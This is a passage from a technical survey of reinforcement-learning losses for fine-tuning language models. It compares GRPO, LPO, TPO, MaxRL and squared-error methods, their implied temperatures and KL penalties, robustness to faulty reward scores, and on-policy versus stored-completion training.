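The first term on the right is GVPO's loss. The second pulls the policy back towards the reference, so the minimum is no longer $\pi^*$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) attributes the difference to using the mean reward in place of $\beta\log Z(x)$. If the four completions of the running example were the only possible ones, equally likely at first, with $\beta=1$, then $\log Z$ would be 1.05 but the mean reward would be 0.5. In the Kimi loss, the target implicit rewards would be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which would require probabilities that add up to 1.74.

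Huang and colleagues show that a larger $\beta$ keeps this bias small but requires more rounds. Matching gaps between pairs avoids the bias. The bias does have one benefit, because the Kimi loss resists a drift in which every sampled completion becomes less probable by the same factor. GVPO's loss, like the softmax loss, doesn't change under such a drift.

According to the theory, the squared-error methods also share a risk. They measure the average error over the sampler's completions, which can be small even when the error is large on a rare completion that the updated policy then makes common. The accuracy required for the proof in each round therefore grows exponentially with the largest error.

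### Outliers and badly scaled scores

Squared error and the softmax loss share an optimum, but they react differently to a faulty score. The table shows the first push on $y_4$, the worst completion, when the reward model scores it correctly and when it makes a large mistake:

| Loss | Score −1 (correct) | Score 20 | Score 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, forward KL | −0.22 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Softmax, reverse KL | −0.38 | +3.6 | +37 |
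| Squared error | −1.5 | +14.3 | +149 |

With squared error, the wrong score of 20 produces a push nearly ten times the largest normal one, so its group can dominate the batch. It also pushes down $y_1$, the best answer, by 3.75. Clipping the overall gradient limits the size of the update but not the faulty group's share of it. Forward KL limits both, but training to convergence on the wrong score would produce the same policy with any of the three losses.

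The bound has a drawback. Suppose the policy has the first three implicit rewards right but has pushed $y_4$ three points too low. Squared error pushes $y_4$ back up by 2.25, while forward KL pushes it up by only 0.03, because $y_4$ has so little weight in either distribution. The stronger correction is useful if the goal is to restore the exact optimum, but it uses much of the update to make a bad answer more probable.

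One advantage of squared error is that random errors in the reward gaps average out. Under a softmax loss, the same errors shrink the gaps, which makes the policy more conservative. Suppose a noisy judge scores the gap between two completions as 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The squared loss is lowest at the average gap, 2. The softmax loss averages the two target probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05.

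The scale of the scores affects both losses. Multiplying all scores by ten makes the squared-error loss's push on each completion ten times larger but keeps the pushes in the same proportions. The same change makes the softmax target put nearly all its weight on the top completion, as it does when $\tau$ is very small. If the scores are too small, both losses provide almost no signal. For squared error, multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor as the scores restores the original optimum. This leaves a constant factor on the gradient, which Adam, the usual optimiser, largely removes.

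Wang's method, GIFT, tries to remove the scale problem by dividing the centred scores and the centred implicit rewards by their standard deviations within the group. This eliminates $\beta$ from the loss, but the loss then no longer determines how far the policy should move. Implicit rewards of 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15 match the example as perfectly as rewards ten times larger. Wang proves that the optimum has the usual form with a penalty strength that varies by prompt, and says that training optimises this strength. But by the same theorem, every positive strength gives zero loss, so the strength a policy ends up with depends on the course of training. The gradient coefficient that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives for GIFT also divides by the implicit rewards' standard deviation, which is zero at the start of training.

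GIFT nevertheless did well in Wang's tests. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 48.8% with GIFT against 35.3% with GRPO, and a 32-billion-parameter model had 61.4% against 53.1%. With GIFT, the smaller model's answers were almost twice as long as with GRPO, and its style-corrected score on Arena-Hard was slightly lower (3.0 against 3.2).

Replacing scores with ranks is a cruder remedy. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the scores in a GRPO-style update with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the highest-scoring completion to −2 for the lowest. A top score of 200 then counts no more than a top score of 3, but the faulty completion still ranks first, and the update loses the reward differences that squared error is meant to match.

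Forward KL is the safer default when a reward model sometimes makes large errors, and Sun and colleagues' experiments also favour the softmax loss over the squared one. Squared error suits scores with a known, limited range, such as the 0 or 1 given to a checked mathematical answer, because no single score can dominate a group.

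## Updating on fresh samples and the link to GRPO

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that uses group averages, samples new completions from the policy throughout training. It has no explicit target distribution, but its first update on each new batch is a reverse-KL step towards a softmax of the scores.

### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper form of PPO. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the score a completion will get, and reinforces tokens according to how far the result beats the prediction. This difference is the *advantage*. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's mean score as the prediction:

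1. Freeze a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and sample $G$ completions per prompt from it.
2. Score every completion.
3. Compute the group-relative advantages $A_i=(s_i-\bar s)/\sigma_G$, where $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token of completion $i$ gets the same advantage.
4. For each token, compute the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ of its probability under the policy in training to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Then take a gradient step that increases

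$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\cdot\text{KL penalty}.$$

5. After one or more such steps, discard the completions and return to step 1.

The function clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a good completion gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad completion gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. At the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Apart from the penalty, the gradient is then

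$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

with each log-probability averaged over the completion's tokens.

The original experiment made only one update per batch, so it never went beyond that first step. It used 64 completions per question, a learned reward model and a penalty of $\beta=0.04$. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. The accuracy of majority votes over many samples also improved, but pass@k did not.

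### Three ways to scale the advantages

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to two divisions in this formula. Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one, so training favours long wrong answers. Dividing by $\sigma_G$ gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. In their tests, wrong answers stopped growing longer during training, and accuracy did not fall. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's up to the factor $G/(G-1)$.

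*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a division but uses the group's mean reward, in a method called MaxRL. It assumes rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$, whereas supervised learning would maximise $\log p$. The two are related by

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

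where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL's gradient with $G$ samples matches the first $G-1$ terms on average, so sampling more completions changes the objective as well as reducing noise. On mathematical reasoning, the paper reports gains of up to 20 times over GRPO in the efficiency of repeated sampling at test time.

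When rewards are 0 or 1, the choice of divisor determines how much each prompt counts. The last three columns below give the total upward push on the correct answers in a group of eight, and the wrong answers get an equal downward push.

| Method | Divisor | Objective in large groups | 1 correct | 4 correct | 7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | none | $p$ | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.109 |
| GRPO | $\sigma_G$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 0.331 | 0.500 | 0.331 |
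| MaxRL | group mean | $\log p$ | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

The first objective follows from *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), which calculates that the expected gradient without the division is $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$. The second is a known limit that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces to the group's standard deviation. GRPO gives a prompt with one success the same weight as a prompt with one failure, while MaxRL gives the prompt with one success seven times as much weight.

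### A GRPO step is a reverse-KL step

*Listwise Policy Optimization*, which introduced the LPO method in May 2026, proves that the first GRPO update on fresh samples fits a softmax target. Let $p$ be the policy's winning-response distribution with $\beta=1$ and the sampler as the reference, so that $\hat r_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)$. Let the target be the softmax of the advantages, $q_i=e^{A_i}/\sum_j e^{A_j}$. The paper claims that GRPO's gradient $g$ equals $-\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ at the moment of sampling.

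The derivative of reverse KL from the earlier section is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial\hat r_k}=p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\right].$$

Immediately after sampling, the policy equals the sampler, so every $\hat r_i$ is 0 and every $p_i$ is $1/G$. Therefore

$$\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}=-A_k+c,\qquad c=\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_j e^{A_j}\Big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of this expression over the group. The advantages sum to zero, so the average is $c$. Subtracting it from the expression leaves $-A_k$, and the derivative is $-A_k/G$. Gradient descent therefore pushes $\hat r_k$ by $+A_k/G$. Since $\nabla_\theta\hat r_k=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$, this is exactly the policy gradient $g$. The proof omits any separate penalty towards a fixed reference policy.

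A softmax ignores constants, so subtracting the mean score doesn't affect the target. Only the divisor remains, and it acts as the reward temperature:

| Method | Target | Temperature, scores 2, 1, 0, −1 | Temperature, 1 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, RLOO | softmax of $s$ | about 1 | about 1 |
| GRPO | softmax of $s/\sigma_G$ | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| MaxRL | softmax of $s/\bar s$ | not applicable | 0.125 |

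The debate over how to normalise advantages is therefore also about how to set $\tau$. Dr. GRPO keeps $\tau$ constant, while in GRPO and MaxRL it varies by group.

### What happens to the second-best answer

For the prompt with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the standard deviation is 1.118 and the advantages are 1.342, 0.447, −0.447 and −1.342. The softmax of these gives the target 0.608, 0.249, 0.102 and 0.042. Forward KL towards the same target starts differently from GRPO:

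| First push | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal to reverse KL | +0.335 | +0.112 | −0.112 | −0.335 |
| Forward KL | +0.358 | −0.001 | −0.148 | −0.208 |

GRPO raises any completion that scores above the group's mean, which is 0.5 here. Forward KL raises a completion only if its target probability exceeds $1/G$, so $e^{A_k}$ must exceed the average of the exponentials. High scores dominate that average, which puts the score threshold above the mean. In this group the threshold is 1.006, slightly above $y_2$'s score of 1, so forward KL does not raise $y_2$ at first. As at $\tau=1$, it begins to raise $y_2$ once the share of $y_1$ has grown, and both losses end with the same gaps.

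When rewards are only 0 or 1, forward KL and GRPO each give all correct completions in a group the same push and all wrong ones another. Because these pushes add up to zero, the two methods' updates point in the same direction within every group, but the methods weight groups differently. At GRPO's temperature, forward KL's total push on the correct answers is 0.62 with one correct out of eight, 0.38 with four and 0.12 with seven. This weighting is much closer to MaxRL's than to GRPO's. Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards therefore mostly compare ways of weighting prompts, and provide little evidence about how to treat the second-best of four graded answers.

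### When the policy moves away from its samples

The equality holds only for the first update. If training takes a second step on the same completions, the policy is no longer the sampler. Let $\delta$ be the largest relative change in any completion's probability since sampling. For $\delta$ below one half and without clipping, *Listwise Policy Optimization* shows that GRPO's coefficient on a completion differs from the reverse-KL coefficient by at most about

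$$\frac{C\,\delta\,(1+\max_i|A_i|)}{G}$$

for some constant $C$. The error is proportional to the drift. The table shows the pushes after a small drift, with implicit rewards of 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15 ($\delta=0.16$), and at an exact match with the target:

| Policy | Loss | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drift | Policy gradient, no clipping | +0.390 | +0.118 | −0.106 | −0.289 |
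| Small drift | Reverse KL | +0.315 | +0.078 | −0.117 | −0.276 |
| Small drift | Forward KL | +0.320 | −0.013 | −0.135 | −0.172 |
| Match | Policy gradient, no clipping | +1.283 | +0.175 | −0.071 | −0.088 |
| Match | Either KL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the policy approaches the target, both KL losses push less, while the policy gradient pushes $y_1$ harder because the policy's probability of $y_1$ has grown relative to the sampler's.

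GRPO relies on clipping to prevent this, but it clips each token separately. If each token's probability rises by 0.27%, far below the 20% limit, a 500-token answer becomes 3.8 times as probable, which is enough for the match in the table. GRPO also multiplies the advantage by each token's ratio rather than the whole answer's, so its push would stay close to the initial +0.335.

### Fitting the target explicitly

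LPO replaces the policy gradient with the loss that the proof suggests:

1. Freeze the policy as the sampler, draw a batch of prompts and sample $G$ completions for each.
2. Compute the rewards, choose $\tau$ and set the target $q$ to the softmax of the rewards divided by $\tau$.
3. Compute $p$ from the current policy's and the sampler's log-probabilities.
4. Push each completion by $q_k-p_k$ for forward KL, or by the reverse-KL coefficient.
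5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining updates on the batch with $q$ fixed, then return to step 1.

The paper proves that if $p$ reaches $q$ exactly, the $p$-weighted average reward rises by $\tau$ times the Jeffreys divergence between the old and new distributions. In the running example at $\tau=1$, it rises from 0.5 to 1.49. But this result covers only the completions already in the group and doesn't guarantee that the policy's next samples will have a higher average reward.

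LPO's updates also stop far short of matching $p$ to its target. The implementation averages log-probabilities over tokens and applies GRPO's 20% limit to each token. In a group with one correct answer out of eight, the correct answer's share of $p$ rises only from 0.125 to 0.18 if all its tokens reach the upper limit and all tokens of the other answers reach the lower one. Its target at GRPO's temperature is 0.75. The fading of the pushes can therefore explain little of LPO's performance on long answers, and the initial pattern of pushes probably matters more.

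Kaddour's Target Policy Optimization (TPO), from April 2026, follows nearly the same loop with forward KL. Its target, described earlier, combines standardised scores with the old policy's group probabilities. TPO uses neither probability ratios nor clipping.

### LPO against policy gradients

*Listwise Policy Optimization* compares the methods in five settings:

- arithmetic puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model
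- competition mathematics with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters
- programming with the 1.7-billion-parameter model
- geometry problems with diagrams, using a 3-billion-parameter vision model

The experiments compared LPO with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL in each setting, using the temperature that each of these policy-gradient methods implies. All 15 comparisons used eight completions per prompt and no penalty towards a reference policy. Forward and reverse LPO each had better accuracy during training in 13 of the 15. Forward LPO did better on pass@k in all 15, and reverse LPO did better in 11.

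These counts ignore the size of each lead. The final mathematics scores are less uniform. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks, and pass@k is the average over four of them:

| Model and temperature | Accuracy: policy gradient | Forward | Reverse | Pass@k: policy gradient | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| 1.7B, Dr. GRPO | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
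| 1.7B, MaxRL | 32.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 42.8 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| 8B, GRPO | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| 8B, Dr. GRPO | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 56.9 |
| 8B, MaxRL | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 60.3 |

The reverse-KL columns are puzzling. Training made two updates per batch, and in the first, reverse LPO has the same coefficients as the policy gradient. The difference should still be slight after one small update, yet the first row shows a gain of 2.5 points. Either the second update matters a great deal or part of the gain is noise between runs. In a separate test on the arithmetic puzzles with one update per batch, the curves for reverse LPO and GRPO were practically indistinguishable, which is consistent with the proof.

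The case for forward LPO is stronger, because its first step does differ. It learned faster early in the one-update test and reached a higher pass@k. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 53,000 harder problems, it took 70 steps to reach the accuracy at which GRPO peaked after 200. The paper attributes these gains to forward KL's tendency to cover every good answer. Another possible explanation is that forward KL, like MaxRL, gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves, where pass@k has the most room to improve.

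### Why pointwise fitting fails

One LPO experiment kept the method's target but dropped the normalisation over the group, using the loss $-\sum_i q_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. This loss weights each completion's log-probability by $q_i$, regardless of what the policy has already learned. Performance dropped severely in this test on mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The loss is a form of weighted maximum likelihood, the class in which *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) places advantage-weighted regression, an older reinforcement-learning method.

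The example shows why. The pointwise pushes are +0.608, +0.249, +0.102 and +0.042, so even the worst answer goes up. Each equals forward KL's first push plus one quarter. On fresh samples, raising every answer by the same amount has no effect on average, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages zero over the policy's own completions, but it adds noise to every update. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the update is only noise, and the model trains on them as if they were examples to copy. On later updates from the same batch, the extra quarter no longer averages to zero and pulls the policy towards whatever it happened to sample.

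### TPO when successes are rare

Kaddour's main tests used the same kind of small transformer as before, which wrote strings of two symbols and received a reward only for a fully correct string. With eight completions per prompt, the percentages of wrong sequences after training were:

| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
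| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |

TPO barely gets worse as successes become rarer. Kaddour also varied the number of passes over each batch, using 32 completions and eight tokens. GRPO's error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. TPO's was 0.02% with one pass, so its advantage doesn't depend on reusing data.

Part of the explanation is again how the methods weight prompts. Kaddour derives each method's update as a multiple of the ordinary supervised gradient for a problem with ten possible answers, one of them correct. When the chance of success is 0.1, the multiple is 0.73 for TPO and 0.33 for GRPO. At 0.9, his formulas give 0.96 for TPO and 3 for GRPO. Relative to the supervised gradient, GRPO thus weights a problem with a 0.9 chance of success nine times as heavily as one with a 0.1 chance, while TPO weights it only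 1.3 times as heavily.

Groups with no correct completions also turned out to be useful. At the start of training, about 90% of groups of 32 completions were of this kind. All completions in such a group have the same score, so the group contributes no gradient on the first update. But when Kaddour removed equal-score groups from GRPO's loss, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Once other groups have moved the policy, the KL penalty on equal-score groups pulls it back towards the sampler, which apparently stabilises training.

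Kaddour's tests on language models were smaller, using two models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters with 16 completions per prompt. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both ended at about 85 to 87% accuracy. On graph-colouring puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO's training score stayed near zero for 300 steps, while TPO's reached about 0.96. With the other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, GRPO scored 0.81 and TPO 0.96. It isn't clear why TPO works so well here, because on long answers its softmax of raw log-probabilities should give almost all the weight to one completion.

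### The objective GRPO optimises in the long run

The implied temperature describes a single step. Without a KL penalty, repeated exact steps compound, as they do when GVPO resets its reference policy. The policy therefore ends up producing only the highest-scoring completions, whatever the temperature.

With a KL penalty, training can settle at a policy that further updates leave unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out what that policy is, ignoring clipping. Let $a(y)$ be the average advantage of completion $y$ in groups sampled from the final policy, and $\bar a$ its mean over that policy. Then

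$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-\big(a(y)-\bar a\big)/\beta}.$$

The standard objective has an exponential of the reward in place of this fraction. Two features of GRPO cause the difference.

The first is the penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which *DeepSeekMath* estimates as $u-\log u-1$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. On fresh samples this estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is wrong because it leaves out how changing the policy changes which completions are sampled. Vojnovic and Yun show that it is instead the gradient of the opposite (forward) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. The fraction above has the same form as the optimum for a forward penalty.

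The division by $\sigma_G$ is the other cause. With two completions, the advantages are +1 and −1 however close the scores are. In large groups, the division amounts to a penalty strength of $\beta\sigma$, which weakens as the policy concentrates on one answer. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with scores that differ by 0.01. At $\beta=0.04$, the probability of the better one is:

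| Objective | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| Standard reward minus KL | 0.56 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.98 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.9996 |

The two GRPO figures would be the same if the scores differed by 3. Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO recovers the standard solution if we drop the standard deviation and weight the penalty by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which corrects the penalty's gradient. The rewards are then multiplied by $1-1/G$, so with four completions the effective penalty strength is $\tfrac43\beta$.

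### From correctness checkers to reward models

Nearly all the experiments in this section scored completions with a program that checks the answer. In LPO's main experiments, rewards were 0 or 1, except that programming problems were scored by the fraction of tests passed, and puzzles and geometry problems gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, trained on labels that came from checking answers. The LPO paper leaves experiments with reward models of human preference to future work.

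The equivalence proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so the pushes in the running example are the same with a reward model. Several practical choices don't transfer as easily.

Removing the KL penalty is the riskiest change, because the penalty keeps the policy near text that a reward model can score accurately. Liu and colleagues drop it because a program that checks answers doesn't have this limit. LPO's main results also come from runs without a reward model, so they don't show how well LPO resists reward model errors.

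Dividing by the mean, as MaxRL does, fails with a reward model because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from each score in the running example gives 1, 0, −1 and −2, with a mean of −0.5. The best answer's advantage becomes $(1+0.5)/(-0.5)=-3$, so training would make that answer less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation limits the damage from one faulty score, since no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. If the reward model wrongly gave $y_4$ a score of 20, GRPO's first push on it would be +0.43, and a score of 200 would give almost the same push. But the division also gives near-ties the same advantages as clear wins. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, centring the scores without dividing them avoids this and keeps $\tau$ near its natural value of 1.

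## Choosing between on-policy and off-policy completions

Fresh samples are slow to generate, because a model writes a new answer one token at a time but can process a stored answer in a single pass. They might still help, either by changing which policy is best or by bringing training closer to the same best policy.

### Does the sampler change the best policy?

If every completion can appear in training and the policy can represent any distribution, the best policy is the same for every sampler. At this optimum, the difference between two completions' implicit rewards equals $(s_i-s_j)/\tau$, which doesn't depend on the sampler. GVPO's uniqueness proof gives the same result for squared error. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to mixtures of sources, where no single source needs to cover everything the optimal policy could write, as long as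 the sources together do.

A policy with limited capacity can't match every gap, and the sampler then decides which errors count. In the blue-whale example, the all-metric answer scores 3, the all-imperial answer 2.5 and the mixed answers 0. The policy's only parameter is $t$, its probability of using imperial units in each sentence. Let $n$ be the number of sentences with imperial units. With $\beta=\tau=1$, the implicit reward is $n\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ plus a constant. Fitting it to the scores by squared error is therefore an ordinary linear regression of score on $n$, in which each answer counts in proportion to its probability under the sampler. The scores at $n=0$, 1 and 2 don't lie on a line, so the slope depends on those weights. If the sampler uses imperial units with probability $u$ in each sentence, the regression gives $\log\frac{t}{1-t}=5.5u-3$:

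| Sampler | $u$ | Fitted $t$ | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly metric | 0.1 | 0.079 | 2.56 |
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.438 | 1.43 |
| Mostly imperial | 0.9 | 0.875 | 1.96 |

The standard objective, reward minus KL penalty, is highest at $t=0.067$. On-policy sampling can reach this value if each fitted policy becomes the next sampler, with $t$ falling from 0.5 to 0.438, then to 0.356, and eventually to 0.067. But if the first sampler is the mostly imperial one, the same procedure settles at 0.81, because metric answers are too rare to change the fit. On-policy sampling concentrates the fit on the answers the policy often writes, which doesn't help it find a better kind that it rarely writes.

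The result for flexible policies also requires a fixed score for each completion. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses IPO trained directly on pairwise choices, where an answer's value is its average win rate against the sampler's other answers and so changes with the sampler. In the earlier contested question, 55% of annotators rank the direct answer first, the balanced one second and the evasive one last, while 45% prefer balanced, then evasive, then direct. By the paper's formula, with a uniform reference policy, the direct answer comes first if the sampler writes the evasive answer less than 10% of the time, and the balanced answer comes first otherwise. A fixed reward model prevents such reversals while the policy trains, although its scores already depend on which answers the annotators compared.

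### Correcting for the sampler

The hidden-completion argument for $q$ assumed that the reference policy wrote all but one of the completions in a group. Suppose a different sampler $\pi_s$ wrote them. The probability that completion $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$ is then proportional to $\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_s(y_i\mid x)$. With $\beta=1$, so that $\tau$ is the penalty strength, substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

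$$q_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau+c_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau+c_j}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\hat r_i+c_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j+c_j}},\qquad c_i=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_s(y_i\mid x).$$

The formula for $p$ comes from the same argument with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The sampler's log-probability therefore appears in both softmaxes. Because $c_i$ is the same in both, the two distributions still match at the original gaps, and the correction only changes how much each completion counts until they match.

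For example, suppose the sampler is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as the reference policy to write $y_1$, the best of the four completions scoring 2, 1, 0 and −1, and equally likely to write the others. At $\tau=1$, the first pushes are:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | +0.394 | −0.013 | −0.163 | −0.218 |
| With correction | +0.153 | +0.215 | −0.122 | −0.247 |

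Answers like $y_1$ turn up 7.4 times too often in the data, so each one receives a smaller push.

Including the term on only one side changes the policy that training aims for. *Listwise Policy Optimization* includes it in $p$ alone, so the match is $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_s\,e^{s/\tau}$, and the sampler takes the role of the reference policy. This is deliberate, but it would be a mistake for anyone who wanted to stay close to the original model.

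The sampler matters more for losses that treat each completion separately. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei et al., 2026) studies weighted fine-tuning, which minimises $-w(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over stored completions. With enough data, this loss fits a policy proportional to $\pi_s(y\mid x)\,w(y)$. If the completions come from the reference policy, the weight $e^{s/\tau}$ gives $\pi^*$. With any other sampler, the weight also needs the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_s$. Without that factor, even unlimited data gives $\pi_s\,e^{s/\tau}$ again, so completions with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under the sampler.

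The correction is also noisy for long answers, because $c_i$ sums over all the tokens. If the two models' log-probabilities differ by 0.10 per token on one 500-token answer and by 0.12 on another, the two values of $c_i$ differ by 10, and one answer gets about 22,000 times the relative weight of the other. Capping the weights limits this noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows that clipping can keep learning sample-efficient without a bound on the probability ratios. Shu and colleagues calculate the bias that a cap introduces in weighted fine-tuning.

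The sampler's probabilities are often unknown. UltraFeedback mixes answers from many models, and human-written answers have no recorded sampling probability. Leaving out $c_i$ is usually sensible with a loss based on gaps within a group, because the target stays correct and only the weighting changes, but with a pointwise loss it changes the target. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the dataset's preferred answers and use the result as the reference policy. This brings the reference closer to the unknown sampler and makes the missing term smaller.

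### What stored completions leave out

Reweighting the data cannot recover completions that are missing from it. Shu and colleagues calculate that if the stored set $S$ holds a share $\pi^*(S)$ of the optimal policy's probability, the best policy that can only produce completions in $S$ falls short of the optimum by $\tau\log\frac{1}{\pi^*(S)}$, where $\tau$ is again the penalty strength.

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, and the penalty strength is 0.1. The optimal policy is then correct 99.6% of the time. About 300 samples from the reference policy are needed for a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer. If the stored set contains none, the shortfall is 0.54, nearly all the gain training could have achieved. Even when correct answers appear, 1,000 samples from the reference policy estimate averages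 under the optimal policy only about as well as 10 samples drawn from that policy, because nearly all the weight falls on those few answers. A smaller penalty moves the optimal policy further from the reference policy without making correct answers easier to find.

A language model generalises between prompts, so the formula understates what real training can achieve. But more passes over the same file can't add a kind of answer that the file lacks. In Shu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen models, which used one run per setting, progress on a fixed sample levelled off, and new samples led to further improvement.

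In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why sampling again from the updated policy helps. Once the first batch is large enough to improve the policy, the policy writes good answers more often, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons and improves it further. For policies with a simple linear structure, they prove that the number of comparisons on-policy DPO needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For any method limited to samples from the initial policy, it grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

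The difference between on-policy and off-policy completions is probably smaller when a reward model supplies scores. Kim and colleagues' offline bound assumes noisy choices between pairs, and averaging out that noise takes much of the data. They prove faster convergence rates for methods that match noiseless reward differences. They also construct a sampler, fixed before training, that needs only two rounds. A well-designed set of completions can therefore replace many rounds of on-policy sampling.

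*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives a more favourable result for stored data in tasks with several steps and random outcomes. Samples from the reference policy always cover the regularised optimum to some degree, so the data required is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. But the exponent grows as the number of steps divided by the penalty strength, so long tasks with a weak penalty require a very large amount of data.

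### NVIDIA's comparison

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the most direct test for aligning chat models. They used their 340-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge, both to score the training data and to grade the results. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 answers from a larger model, then trained them further with different preference losses, using 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

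For offline training, the fine-tuned model wrote all the completions before training began. DPO and the other pairwise losses used the highest-scoring completion and a random other one. For online training, the current policy wrote four new completions per prompt at every step. The table shows how often the judge scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's, on 1,024 held-out chat prompts and on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts:

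| Loss, completions per prompt | 8B, chat | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Offline* | | | | |
| DPO, 2 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO, 2 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO, 2 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Softmax, 2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Softmax, 4 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared error, 2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
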